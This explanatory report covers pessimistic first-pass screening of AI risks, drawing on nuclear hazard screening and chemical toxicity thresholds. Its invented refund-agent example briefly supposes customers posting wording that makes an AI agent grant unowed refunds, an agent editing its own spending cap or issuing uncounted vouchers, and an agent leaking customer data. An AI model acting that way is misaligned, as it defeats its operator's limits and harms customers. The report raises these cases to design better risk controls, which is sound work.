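# Using Pessimistic First-Pass Estimates to Decide Which AI Risks Need Deep Evaluation

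## What a pessimistic first pass is and when its logic holds

A pessimistic first pass is a way to sort risks with little effort. An assessor assumes the worst about each risk, compares the result with a limit, and drops the risks that stay under it. The rest get a closer study, which takes more work. Nuclear engineers and chemical regulators have worked this way for decades, and some people who test artificial intelligence (AI) now propose a version for their field.

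A pessimistic first pass is meant for organizations that face more AI risks than they can study closely. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Some entries probably overlap, because writers on AI often use different words for the same concern. A firm with a customer chatbot can quickly rule out others, but it will still have too many left to study each one closely.

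Close study is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running a leading model through GAIA once, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829. At that price, one benchmark run for each of the 1,725 entries would cost about $4.9 million for one model, and a deep study of a risk usually takes more than one.

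Evaluators are also short of usable tests. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that companies and outside evaluators struggle to measure them. Cisco built an internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models, and a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular test.

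Chemical regulators faced the same difficulty earlier and on a larger scale. Canada's environmental protection law requires the government to consider 23,000 substances. For an agency in that position, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types* recommends a quick, inexpensive first assessment that uses simple models, readily available data and conservative assumptions. The results are highly uncertain. After each round, the assessor asks whether the estimate is detailed and reliable enough for its purpose, and refines it only if it is not.

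### The terms

A *screening pass* is a low-effort first assessment used to decide whether a risk gets a *deep evaluation*, a detailed and labor-intensive assessment that aims to estimate the risk realistically. A risk is *screened out* if the assessor drops it without a deep evaluation because its estimate in the screening pass falls below a set value, called the *screening criterion*.

A screening pass can go wrong in two ways. A *miss*, or false negative, is a serious risk that the assessor screens out, so nobody examines it further. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a minor risk that the assessor sends to deep evaluation, which wastes evaluators' time. How rare misses must be depends on how much harm one would cause.

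Risk estimates differ in how cautious they are. A 2013 glossary of risk terms from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a *best estimate* as one that uses the most realistic assumptions available, with no bias towards caution or optimism. A *conservative analysis* is meant to give a worse result than that, though not necessarily worse than every credible value. A *bounding analysis* uses the worst credible value throughout, so the true risk should not exceed its result. The glossary's example is the chance that a plant operator makes a mistake. A conservative analyst picks a probability that the true one is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analyst assumes the mistake happens by setting the probability to 1.0.

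The nuclear industry recognises several grades of conservatism between these points. For the top grade, a bounding analysis, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017; PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments) requires the worst credible value for both the likelihood and the outcome. An analysis that uses the worst credible value for only one of them counts as conservative. The other value must then be at least realistic, because optimism there can cancel out the pessimism. For example, if an assessor overstates the likelihood of an accident threefold but understates the damage fivefold, the estimated risk is only three fifths of the true risk.

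These definitions rely heavily on the word "credible". Drouin and colleagues call an outcome credible if relevant experts can believe in it and it has a sound technical basis. The bound therefore depends on what experts can imagine and defend. They also point out that nobody could check a numerical claim about the bound, such as that it lies above 95% of the possible values, without first doing the best-estimate analysis that the bound was meant to avoid.

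Other sources use the term more loosely. The EPA page says that screening assessments typically aim at a "high-end" exposure, meaning one above roughly the 90th percentile of the population but no higher than that of the most exposed person. This estimate is conservative, but it does not bound the risk to everybody, since a few people may be exposed to more.

### The inference

Let R be the true size of a risk, U the pessimistic estimate of it, and T the screening criterion, all on the same scale. The scale might be pounds lost per day, or the expected number of reactor core damage accidents per year (the core damage frequency). The argument for dropping a risk is then one line long:

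If R ≤ U and U < T, then R < T.

A pessimistic first pass saves work because the assessor never has to find out what R is and can use a crude U. U can be a thousand times too high, but it must not be lower than R.

If U is above T, we can conclude only that the risk needs more work, because R may lie anywhere from zero up to U. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the reactor maker Westinghouse, provides a recent example. It gives a simple estimate of how often a meteorite would devastate a given plant site, about 6 in 100 million per year. Older plants may drop an external hazard from their analysis if it contributes less than 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency, so they could drop the meteorite. For newer designs, which have a much lower risk to begin with, the criterion falls to about 1 in 100 million, so the meteorite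 stays in. The engineers think the extra analysis has no measurable benefit to safety, and their employer would be spared some of it if the criterion changed, but their arithmetic shows that an estimate can be above T without any new evidence that the hazard is serious.

Simple tests of AI models have a similar asymmetry. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with easy tests, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of risk, so evaluators then need a harder test.

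If R ≤ U holds for every risk on the list, the first pass produces no misses, because any risk with R at or above T also has U at or above T and goes forward. All the errors are then false alarms, and more pessimism produces more of them. An assessor who is pessimistic enough will drop nothing, and the effort spent on the first pass will be wasted.

### Where the premises can fail

U might not lie above R, as the meteorite estimate illustrates. It is described as a simplified conservative analysis, but not all of its inputs are pessimistic. It assumes that a wind of 100 miles per hour would wreck the plant, which is pessimistic, but it uses best estimates for the speed of incoming objects (the average) and the angle of impact (the most likely). For objects more than 1.5 kilometres across, it multiplies the frequency by the share of the Earth's surface that the blast would cover. According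 to a footnote, this may be optimistic, since an impact of that size could affect the whole planet. Without this reduction, those objects alone would contribute about 7 in 10 million per year, more than ten times the published total.

The list of risks may be incomplete. A risk that nobody listed has no U, so the inference does not cover it. A single entry can also be incomplete. Drouin and colleagues describe a pipe break that drains coolant from a reactor. An analyst who considers only breaks from 8 to 24 inches wide and uses the worst of them has not bounded the risk, because a smaller or larger break might do more harm. The frequency must also cover the full range of possible break sizes.

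An assessor may apply the criterion to each risk separately, without adding up the dropped risks. If the assessor drops n risks, each below T, this shows only that their total is below n times T, which can be large when the list is long. An analyst could also, deliberately or not, split one serious scenario into many small ones and drop them all. Drouin and colleagues guard against this by also limiting the total. Each dropped accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. If the two limits conflict, the limit on the total prevails.

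### An invented example: refunds

Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent that holds 2,000 customer conversations a day and may refund up to £50 in each. The retailer has decided it can tolerate wrongful refunds of less than £10,000 a day without further study, so T is £10,000.

For the pessimistic estimate, the assessor assumes that every conversation ends in a full refund that the customer was not owed, which is like setting the operator's chance of error to 1.0. With 2,000 conversations a day and £50 per refund, the loss is £100,000 a day. U is ten times T, so the risk remains a candidate for deep evaluation. The true loss might be £300 a day or £90,000, and the assessor can't tell which from this estimate.

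The retailer could now pay for a deep evaluation of how the agent handles refund requests, or it could program the payment software to refuse all further refunds once the day's total reaches £5,000. With that cap, the most the retailer can lose is £5,000 a day, however badly the agent behaves, so the assessor can screen the risk out. But after 100 full refunds, a customer with a good claim must wait until the next day, and that belongs on the list as a separate risk.

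A colleague proposes an easier alternative based on the past year's logs, in which no more than 2% of conversations ended in a wrongful refund. At that rate, the colleague estimates, at most 40 conversations a day would end in one, losing at most £2,000, and no cap would be needed.

| Basis of the figure | Highest daily loss | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| £50 limit and 2,000 conversations | £100,000 | The limit works, and traffic does not grow |
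| Hard daily cap | £5,000 | The payment software counts and stops every refund |
| At most 2% wrongful refunds | £2,000 | Customers and agent go on behaving as they did |

The £2,000 figure is the lowest of the three and the least reliable. It depends on an assumption about behaviour, and the logs come from a period when few customers were trying to cheat. If a customer finds wording that consistently produces a refund and posts it online, the rate could approach 100% and the loss £100,000, fifty times the supposed maximum, even if the agent hasn't changed. The cap would still limit that day's loss to £5,000, because the payment software enforces it whatever customers or the agent do.

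Many bounds that look solid combine enforced limits with assumptions. In the £100,000 estimate, the system enforces the £50 limit, but 2,000 conversations is just the usual traffic. Somebody who scripts 10,000 conversations in a day could take £500,000 unless the system also enforces a limit of 2,000. Enforced bounds need checking too. If the agent can issue vouchers that the software does not count, or has permission to edit the cap, the £5,000 figure again depends on an assumption about what the agent will do. Physical barriers have the same weakness. Drouin and colleagues mention plants that screen out tornadoes as a risk because barriers would stop the flying debris, but this argument fails whenever a crew moves a barrier for a job. They ask analysts to revisit screening decisions when a plant changes, and a retailer has the same reason to do so when it gives its agent a new tool.

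A sound bound on one agent's losses also doesn't limit the total across agents. If the retailer runs 30 such agents, each with its own £5,000 daily cap, each passes the screen, but together they could lose £150,000 a day.

Now suppose the agent shows one customer the address and order history of another. The refund cap and the 2% assumption still hold, but they limit only the money paid out in refunds. If the assessor listed "wrongful refunds" and forgot "leak of customer data", the calculation would be correct and the agent would pass the screen despite the risk of a leak. The leak needs its own entry and its own criterion. A different kind of enforced bound may also be possible, such as a database that lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's record.

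People who manage risks disagree about how to use pessimistic estimates. Nuclear regulators let an assessor drop a risk if a pessimistic estimate puts it below the criterion, as long as the combined risk of everything dropped is small. Some people in computer security favour using these estimates to rank risks, so that the worst get attention first, but never to drop any. Critics of deliberate pessimism want best estimates from the start, because exaggerated figures distort comparisons between risks. Others doubt that anyone can prove an upper bound on the harm an AI system might do, and want organisations to assess every important risk in depth.

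## The case for dropping bounded risks: nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers drop most of the hazards on their lists without studying them closely. Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018), in *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, began with 73 natural and 24 man-made hazards that might threaten the country's two nuclear sites, Doel and Tihange. They ruled out all but four groups: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of the main cooling water supply and loss of power from the grid.

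The usual argument for dropping bounded risks is that nobody has the resources to study every risk in detail. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, catalogues about 68 external hazards, meaning threats such as storms and plane crashes that come from outside a plant's systems. A detailed risk model of each would be impractical, according to EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*.

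Another argument for formal screening is that it makes the choice of risks more open. In *Analysis of the LaSalle Unit 2 Nuclear Power Plant*, Ravindra and Banon observed that earlier risk studies had analysed some hazards in detail and dismissed others, including aircraft crashes and external floods, using available data and judgement. They wanted a formal procedure that would make analysts consider every hazard and record how they chose between them. This argument is harder to answer than the one about cost, because an organisation with limited staff will leave some risks unstudied whatever its policy, and a formal screen at least leaves a record that other people can check.

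### Core damage as the common measure

Engineers can compare the risks a tornado and a plane crash pose to a nuclear plant by converting both to the same measure, core damage frequency. They do this with *probabilistic safety assessment* (PSA), which Americans call probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the grid, and traces what could happen next. The diesel generators may start or fail, and the operators may respond in time or too late. Each branch has a probability, and some end with damage to the reactor core. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the branches that end this way.

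The *conditional core damage probability* is the chance of core damage once a hazard has struck. The two quantities are related by a simple product:

core damage frequency from a hazard = frequency of the hazard × conditional core damage probability

A hazard can therefore be common and still add very little risk. Fiely and colleagues estimate that a solar storm stronger than the one of March 1989, which blacked out Quebec for nine hours, occurs about once every 50 years. Such a storm could cut off a plant's grid power for a long time, but in the new reactor designs they consider, the chance that this leads to core damage is about one in a million or less. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of roughly 2 in 100 million per year or less.

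### Where the procedure came from

The procedure dates from the early 1980s. A guide that the NRC published in 1983 set out the general steps, but it gave detailed methods only for earthquakes, floods and fires. Ravindra and Banon (1992), in *Methods for External Event Screening Quantification*, supplied simple calculations for other hazards, including tornadoes, aircraft impacts, chemical releases and fragments thrown out by a broken turbine. They had finished the manuscript in 1985. They divide the work into three stages:

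1. Identify the hazards and do an initial screening.
2. Do a bounding analysis of the hazards that remain.
3. Do a detailed risk analysis of those that the bounding analysis could not remove.

Ravindra and Banon tried the method on LaSalle, a two-reactor plant in Illinois. The wider project had already chosen earthquakes, internal fires and internal floods for detailed study because earlier assessments had found them important. Ravindra and Banon screened the other hazards and concluded that none needed the same treatment. They dropped tornadoes, aircraft crashes, explosions on nearby transport routes and flooding from the Illinois River.

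Ravindra and Banon reviewed the risk assessments published by then and found that only earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme winds had contributed more than negligibly to a plant's risk. This is weak evidence that screening is safe. The LaSalle study acknowledges that most of those assessments had not treated the other hazards in any depth, so they were unlikely to reveal a large contribution from one of them.

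### From 68 hazards to a handful

Analysts at US plants now mostly work from the hazard catalogue that EPRI published in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and revised in 2015. It lists about 50 natural hazards, 12 man-made ones and 6 others. Staff at each site are supposed to check it against their surroundings and add any hazards it lacks.

They then drop hazards on qualitative grounds, without calculating a frequency. EPRI accepts four grounds, and the Belgian study has an example of each:

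- The hazard cannot happen at the site. Belgium has no permafrost, sandstorms or avalanches.
- It develops so slowly that staff can deal with it in time. Golovchuk and Van Opstal put an infestation of rodents in this group.
- Another hazard that the plant can already withstand is at least as bad. Hail does less damage than debris from a tornado, and its weight on a roof is less than that of snow.
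- Even at its worst it cannot damage the equipment that shuts the reactor down safely. Fog is an example.

Some of these decisions need more thought than others. The West Eifel volcanic field in Germany is about 125 km from Tihange, and under international guidance, engineers should consider ash from volcanoes within 300 km. Golovchuk and Van Opstal still dropped this risk because an eruption is unlikely, most of the ash from a past eruption in the region fell near the volcano, and the prevailing wind at Tihange does not blow from the volcanic field.

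For the remaining hazards, analysts calculate a pessimistic figure, which can take very little arithmetic. Every year 100 to 150 tons of old satellites and rocket parts re-enter the atmosphere, and most of it burns up. Golovchuk and Van Opstal assumed that 150 tons come down and destroy a combined area of one square kilometre. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so the chance that a particular square kilometre is destroyed is about 2 in a billion per year. A nuclear site covers more than one square kilometre, and other parts of the calculation are open to question. But the result is 500 times below the limit of 1 in a million that the Belgian study sets for the frequency of a hazard, so even a hundredfold error would not change the decision. Screening is most convincing in cases like this, where a short calculation is enough to decide and a detailed study could add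 only unnecessary precision.

Other hazards take longer. Ravindra and Banon use aircraft to show how an analyst can add detail only as far as necessary:

1. Estimate how often an aircraft would hit the plant, and assume that every hit damages the core. If the result is no more than 1 in 10 million per year, stop.
2. If it is higher, estimate which structures an aircraft could actually break.
3. Leave out structures whose loss would not damage the core. The plant can manage without its diesel generators, for example, as long as it still has power from the grid.
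4. If the estimate is still too high, model the plant's systems and the possible accident sequences.

They expected to need the last step only in rare cases. Any hazard that stays above the limit goes into the full PSA.

### Three grades of pessimism

The aircraft example starts with an extreme assumption and gradually replaces it with more realistic ones. Drouin and colleagues distinguish three grades of numerical screening, ordered from extreme to realistic assumptions: bounding, conservative but not bounding, and realistic but limited. A fire in one room of a plant shows how they differ.

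In a bounding analysis, the analyst counts every fire that could start in a room, however small, and assumes that each one disables all the equipment there. The analyst also assumes that sprinklers and other defences do nothing to limit the damage.

In a conservative analysis, the analyst might use a pessimistic fire model to find which ignition sources could damage important equipment. The analyst then leaves the other sources out of the count, which lowers the estimated frequency.

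A realistic but limited analysis examines one room in more detail. The analyst assesses each accident sequence that a fire could cause separately and drops those that are rare enough. This may produce a full best estimate for that room, though not for the whole plant.

Suppose that a fire starts in the room once in 500 years, and that losing all the equipment would lead to core damage one time in 1,000. The bounding estimate is then 2 in a million per year. Drouin and colleagues give 1 in 10 million as a limit for a single fire compartment, so the room fails by a factor of 20. If the fire model then shows that only one fire in 50 could harm important equipment, the estimate drops to 4 in 100 million and the room passes. (It must also pass a separate limit on large early releases of radioactivity.)

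Analysts generally reduce pessimism only as far as they need to get an item below the limit, and Drouin and colleagues accept that some reduction may be necessary. This saves work but weakens the guarantee. The decision to pass a room on the bounding estimate will be right even if the analyst is wrong about almost everything that happens during a fire. The room in the example, however, passes only if the fire model is right about the other 49 fires in 50. In the notation of the previous section, the premise that R ≤ U is secure at the top grade but depends on judgement at lower grades.

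### The numerical limits

An analyst at an older US plant may drop an external hazard if a demonstrably conservative analysis supports either of these statements:

- The core damage frequency from the hazard is below 1 in a million per year (10⁻⁶).
- The frequency of the hazard is below 1 in 100,000 per year (10⁻⁵), and the conditional core damage probability is below 0.1.

The two tests agree because core damage frequency is the hazard's frequency multiplied by the conditional probability that it damages the core, and 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. A hazard that meets the second test must therefore also meet the first, but not the reverse. For example, a hazard that strikes once in 1,000 years and damages the core one time in 10,000 has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. It passes the first test easily but is too common to pass the second. The second test is useful because the analyst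 only needs to know that the conditional probability is less than one in ten, not its exact value.

The figure of 1 in a million seems to come from a limit on the whole plant. Operators of US plants can request certain changes based on their risk as long as the plant's total core damage frequency is no more than about 1 in 10,000 per year. Fiely and colleagues infer that the designers of the criterion wanted a hazard to contribute less than 1% of that limit.

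Drouin and colleagues give further limits for initiating events, which become stricter as fewer defences stand between the event and the core.

| Frequency of the initiating event | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million per year | It is less than 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and the core is safe unless two separate sets of safety equipment also fail for unrelated reasons |
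| Below 1 in 10 million per year | It is less than 1% of that core damage frequency, and the event does not damage the core directly or open a path out of the containment building |
| Below 1 in 100 million per year | Nothing |

An analyst can also drop a hazard if it is at least 100 times rarer than another hazard on the list and could not have worse consequences, because it would add little to the risk already in the model.

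### Checks on the calculation

A low number can mislead an analyst in several ways, and the procedure has a check for some of them.

Engineers call a sudden jump in consequences a cliff edge. Suppose a flood wall protects a plant. Water just below the top of the wall does no harm, but water just above it may disable every pump in the building. If the analyst assumed a conditional probability of core damage of 0.1 and the true value above the wall is close to 1, the estimated core damage frequency is up to ten times too low. EPRI therefore asks for a lower limit for dropping hazards that may have a cliff edge. In Belgium, Golovchuk and Van Opstal lowered their limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per year.

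The tests above apply to the *design-basis* event, the most severe one that the plant's designers prepared for. Smaller events do less damage but happen more often, so Drouin and colleagues say the analyst must also confirm that no smaller version of a hazard would exceed the limit before dropping it entirely. For example, a flood expected once in 100 years is a thousand times more frequent than one expected once in 100,000 years. To keep the yearly chance of core damage below 1 in a million, the 100-year flood must damage the core less than one time in 10,000.

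An analyst can easily leave out smaller events, as the published estimates for meteorites show. Golovchuk and Van Opstal counted only objects of about 100 metres or more, which are large enough to leave a crater and arrive less than once in 5,200 years. They treated smaller ones as a local nuisance, citing the meteor about 20 metres across that broke windows and brought down a factory roof in Chelyabinsk in 2013. But in the Westinghouse estimate by Fiely and colleagues, about half the total comes from objects 25 to 50 metres across, which strike the Earth about once a century. Their pessimistic assumption about wind may make that figure too high. An older plant could drop meteorites from its analysis under either estimate, but the choice of sizes would matter at a newer plant, which has a lower limit.

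Analysts must also check that the plant matches the description on which the screening relies. Drouin and colleagues expect them to do this with a *walkdown*, an inspection on foot, or by interviewing the designers if the plant has not been built. Ravindra and Banon toured the LaSalle site in April 1984 with a member of the NRC's staff. They checked that the outside doors were leak-tight and counted loose objects that a tornado could throw. They also noticed that the plant's tall stack could fall on buildings that mattered for safety, and dropped the concern only after the owner showed that the stack could withstand the tornado that the plant was designed for. They did not look for plans for new industry or airports nearby, relying instead on the plant's existing safety report, although planners were then considering two airport sites in the area.

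Under the strictest rule, from Drouin and colleagues, an analyst cannot drop a hazard on the grounds that the plant meets its design basis or the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use to review licence applications. Their reason is that a plant can meet both and still have a calculated core damage frequency above the limit. The 2013 edition of the main US standard for these assessments was more lenient, accepting compliance with the review plan as a sufficient reason to drop a hazard. At LaSalle, Ravindra and Banon accepted the design basis for some hazards but not for earthquakes, floods and extreme winds, which could exceed it.

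Drouin and colleagues have the better argument when a hazard has no natural upper limit. A design basis describes what the designers prepared for, so citing it doesn't establish how often something worse will happen.

An analyst assessing a nuclear plant may not drop an accident by assuming from the start that operators would rescue the situation. If an accident requires several human errors, the analyst should not normally set their joint probability below 1 in 100,000. The errors may have a common cause, such as an operator falling ill, and multiplying their separate probabilities would not account for this.

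### How the limits differ between countries

Countries that agree on the screening method use different numbers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) compares practice in six countries and several international bodies.

| Country | Frequency per year | What the figure limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 1 million | Core damage from the hazard |
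| Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | Core or fuel damage from the hazard |
| Canada (existing reactors) | 1 in 10 million | Large releases of radioactivity caused by the hazard |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | Events more severe than the design basis |
| Germany | 1 in 100,000 for earthquakes, 1 in 10,000 for floods | Events more severe than the design basis |
| Russia | 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, 1 in 1 million for man-made ones | Events more severe than the design basis |

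The figures for Finland, Germany and Russia look lax beside the others because they measure something different. A flood that exceeds the design basis damages the core only if the plant's remaining defences also fail. Germany generally does not screen hazards. Its rules state how a plant must deal with each one, and they require designers to assume the crash of a Phantom fighter jet, however unlikely that is.

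The United States and Switzerland measure nearly the same thing, but their limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The Belgian estimate for falling satellites, 2 in a billion per year, would fall well below the US limit but above the Swiss one. Swiss analysts might still be able to drop the hazard, because their rules also exempt hazards with a negligible effect on core damage frequency. No calculation about satellites could settle which country is right, because the limits differ in how much risk each country is willing to leave unexamined. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many of the documents that give a limit do not include the reason for choosing it.

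Most of them do not explain how to treat uncertainty either. An estimate of a rare event is a range, so a rule that requires it to be below 1 in a million should specify which point in the range must meet that limit. The US standard uses the mean and Finland's uses the median. The choice can decide the result. The agency cites an estimate for small coolant leaks in which the 5th percentile is 1 in a million per year and the 95th is 1 in 1,000. If that uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common assumption for such data, the median is about 3 in 100,000 and the mean is nine times that. A hazard with a similar spread could pass in one country and fail in another with the same limit and the same evidence.

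Even the worst credible value can depend on a chosen frequency limit. Some natural hazards, such as earthquakes in active regions, have no useful physical maximum. For these, a European research project that the agency reviewed recommends choosing a very low frequency, perhaps 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million per year, and treating the event of that frequency as the worst credible one. The resulting bound is only a decision about how rare an event to ignore.

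### What makes screening work here

Nuclear engineers can set believable bounds because they know the physical system, have records of how it fails, and have other people check their work.

The LaSalle analysts had drawings of the plant and knew the thickness of its walls, from 12 inches around the diesel generators to two feet around most of the reactor building. They also knew that structures built for certain earthquake and tornado loads can withstand a blast pressure of 3 pounds per square inch. If an explosion on the nearest railway could not produce that pressure at the plant, they could drop it from their analysis without estimating how often such explosions happen. This works because concrete behaves much the same from year to year, and train explosions and meteorites are not aimed at its weak points. In the refund example, customers might well look for weak points in the retailer's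 agent.

Records help with hazards that occasionally strike plants. For lightning, Golovchuk and Van Opstal used 66 incidents at US plants between 1992 and 2003, covering 1,226 reactor-years of operation. Plants lost grid power in 21 of these incidents, and reactors shut down without equipment damage in 18. They adjusted these rates for Belgium's lower lightning density and put them into their existing risk model. They had no comparable records for extreme solar storms. They started with a rate of one storm in 150 years and multiplied it by 0.1, their engineering judgement of the chance that such a storm would severely affect Belgian plants. The result was close to their limit and would have been ten times higher without that factor.

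Review matters most for dropped hazards, because no later study will expose a mistake. At LaSalle, a senior consultant reviewed the results and outsiders audited the project. EPRI asks for a complete record of the team, data, criteria and each decision for other engineers and regulators to review. It notes that people sometimes overlook this documentation. It also recommends checking every year for new information, such as a changed climate projection, that might bring a dropped hazard back into the analysis.

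EPRI acknowledges that the method needs at least a bounding figure for how often the hazard occurs and how likely it is to damage the core, and that these figures may not be available. A limit on core damage can also miss other kinds of harm, such as an accident involving spent fuel.

The screening takes little effort partly because the laborious modelling has already been done. To estimate a conditional core damage probability, analysts usually rely on the plant's existing PSA, which describes how its pumps, generators and operators can fail. Without such a model, or other evidence about the consequences, they would have to set the conditional probability to 1. They could then drop only hazards that occur less than once in a million years, so a solar storm that comes every 50 years would need a detailed study even if it could hardly harm the plant.

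## The case for a generic safe level: untested chemicals

Nuclear engineers can bound a hazard because they have a detailed model of the plant, but toxicologists often know far less about a chemical. A laboratory may find a trace of a substance in food and work out its structure and roughly how much of it people eat, even though nobody has tested its effects. Toxicologists can still screen the substance by taking the doses of similar chemicals that animals tolerated in past studies and setting a limit well below almost all of them.

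The *threshold of toxicological concern* is a generic daily intake below which an untested chemical is presumed to pose no appreciable risk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, uses it to decide whether a substance needs a more detailed assessment, according to its glossary entry *threshold of toxicological concern*.

The idea goes back to 1967, when Frawley collected 220 two-year studies of chemicals fed to rodents. Among the chemicals that were not heavy metals or pesticides, only acrylamide harmed the animals at less than 100 parts per million of their diet. Frawley divided that figure by 100 for safety, and by a further 10 because his data were incomplete. He proposed that people could safely eat any chemical outside those two groups, tested or not, at up to 0.1 parts per million of their diet.

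### From animal studies to a threshold

The thresholds now used for most chemicals come from Munro, Ford and colleagues (1996), in *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels*. They compiled studies of 613 organic substances, including pesticides, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals. From each study they took the no-effect dose, the highest dose at which the researchers saw no effect on the animals. This gave them 2,941 doses, and they kept the lowest for each substance.

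They were cautious in several other ways. If a substance had only a shorter study, they divided its no-effect dose by three to allow for harm that might appear over a lifetime. They also kept results they doubted, such as one study's report of birth defects from isopropyl alcohol at a tiny dose, which nothing else known about the substance supported.

A study also had to find some effect at a higher dose, which showed that it could detect harm. Munro and colleagues made an exception for substances, such as major food ingredients, that were harmless even at the highest dose tested. For these they used that highest dose, which probably understates how much is safe.

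They then sorted the substances with a scheme that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. It consists of 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure, and leads to one of three *Cramer classes*:

- Class I substances have simple structures that the body processes efficiently. Propylene glycol is one.
- Class II substances are less well understood but show no clear sign of toxicity. Maltol, a flavouring, is one.
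- Class III substances have structures that suggest toxicity, or at least give no strong reason to presume safety. Chlorobenzene is one.

Munro and colleagues also tried a scheme from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it was so cautious that it put all but 16 of the 613 substances in its most toxic group. The Cramer scheme separated the substances much better, with median no-effect doses of 116 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day in Class I, 26 in Class II and 9 in Class III.

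The threshold for each class follows from a short formula:

threshold = 5th percentile of the no-effect doses × body weight ÷ 100

The 5th percentile is the dose that about 95% of the substances in the class exceed. Toxicologists usually divide by 100 when they apply animal results to people, allowing a factor of ten for differences between species and another factor of ten for differences between individuals.

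For Class III, with 448 substances, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The 5th percentile is 0.15 mg per kilogram per day.
2. For a person weighing 60 kg, that is 9 mg a day.
3. Dividing by 100 gives 0.09 mg, or 90 micrograms (µg), a day.

EFSA uses the same figure in its *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019). Its values for the other two classes also match the 1996 results, apart from rounding.

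| Group | 5th percentile (mg per kg per day) | Threshold (µg per kg per day) | Threshold for a 60 kg adult (µg per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 3.0 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Class II | 0.91 | 9 | 540 |
| Class III | 0.15 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | Separate data | 0.3 | 18 |
| Substances that may damage DNA | Different method | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

Organophosphates have their own row because many are insecticides designed to attack the nervous system. Kroes, Renwick and colleagues (2004), in *Structure-based thresholds of toxicological concern (TTC)*, found that the Class III threshold was too high for them and adopted one five times lower. EFSA later applied this lower threshold to carbamates too.

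The figures in the table are approximate. Munro and colleagues read the percentiles from a smooth curve fitted to the data. Taken directly from the data, the Class III percentile is 0.12 instead of 0.15, which would lower the threshold from 90 µg to 72 µg. Class II has only 28 substances, so just one or two lie below its 5th percentile. For this reason, EFSA recommended in 2012 that Class II chemicals be treated as Class III, but it later returned to the separate Class II value.

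### Substances that may damage DNA

The formula needs a dose that does no harm. For chemicals that react directly with DNA, regulators usually assume that no such dose exists and that even a small amount raises the risk of cancer slightly. Kroes and colleagues therefore started from a risk they considered negligible, one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, and looked for an intake at which most carcinogens would pose less than that risk.

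The analysis used data on 730 carcinogens. For each, it took the dose that gives tumours to half the animals and assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose. Reducing the risk from one in two to one in a million therefore means dividing the dose by 500,000. For example, if half the animals develop tumours at 1.25 mg per kilogram per day, the calculated risk falls to one in a million at 0.0025 µg per kilogram per day. This is the threshold in the last row of the table, 600 times lower than the one for Class III.

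The straight line is pessimistic because it ignores the body's ability to repair DNA. Kroes and colleagues consider it a worst case for any one carcinogen. But the threshold is not a worst case across all carcinogens, since some are more potent than the one in the example. *Origin of the TTC values for compounds that are genotoxic and/or carcinogenic* (Boobis, Brown and colleagues, 2017) traces the figure to an FDA analysis of 343 carcinogens from the 1980s. At this intake, about 15% of them exceeded the one-in-a-million risk. The FDA's analyst then assumed that 20% of new food-packaging substances would be carcinogens. Since 20% of 15% is 3%, the threshold would protect people in 97% of cases.

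Much of that reassurance comes from assuming that 20% of new substances are carcinogens, which is a separate matter from how potent carcinogens are. At an intake ten times higher, the chance of staying within the accepted risk is 63% if every new substance is a carcinogen and 96% if one in ten is. Boobis and colleagues report that experts at a workshop discussed at length which share to assume and did not agree.

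The accepted risk is also a policy choice. For impurities in medicines already on the market, an international guideline allows one extra cancer in 100,000 because patients benefit from the drug. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 1.5 µg a day.

### EFSA's decision tree

An assessor screens a chemical by working through a series of questions, starting with the most dangerous possibilities. More and colleagues divide this process into ten steps, but the list below combines each question with the comparison that follows it.

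1. Does the method apply? It does not if the substance is on the exclusion list or there are already enough data to assess it. It also does not apply if EU food law requires toxicity data, as it does for pesticides and food additives.
2. Might the substance react with DNA or cause cancer? If so, compare the intake with 0.0025 µg per kilogram per day.
3. If not, is it an organophosphate or a carbamate? If so, compare the intake with 0.3 µg.
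4. If not, is it in Class III? If so, compare the intake with 1.5 µg.
5. If not, is it in Class II? If so, compare the intake with 9 µg.
6. If not, it is in Class I. Compare the intake with 30 µg.

If the intake is below the relevant threshold, the assessor concludes that harm is unlikely and gives the substance low priority. If it is above, the assessor needs another method, such as a full study of that substance.

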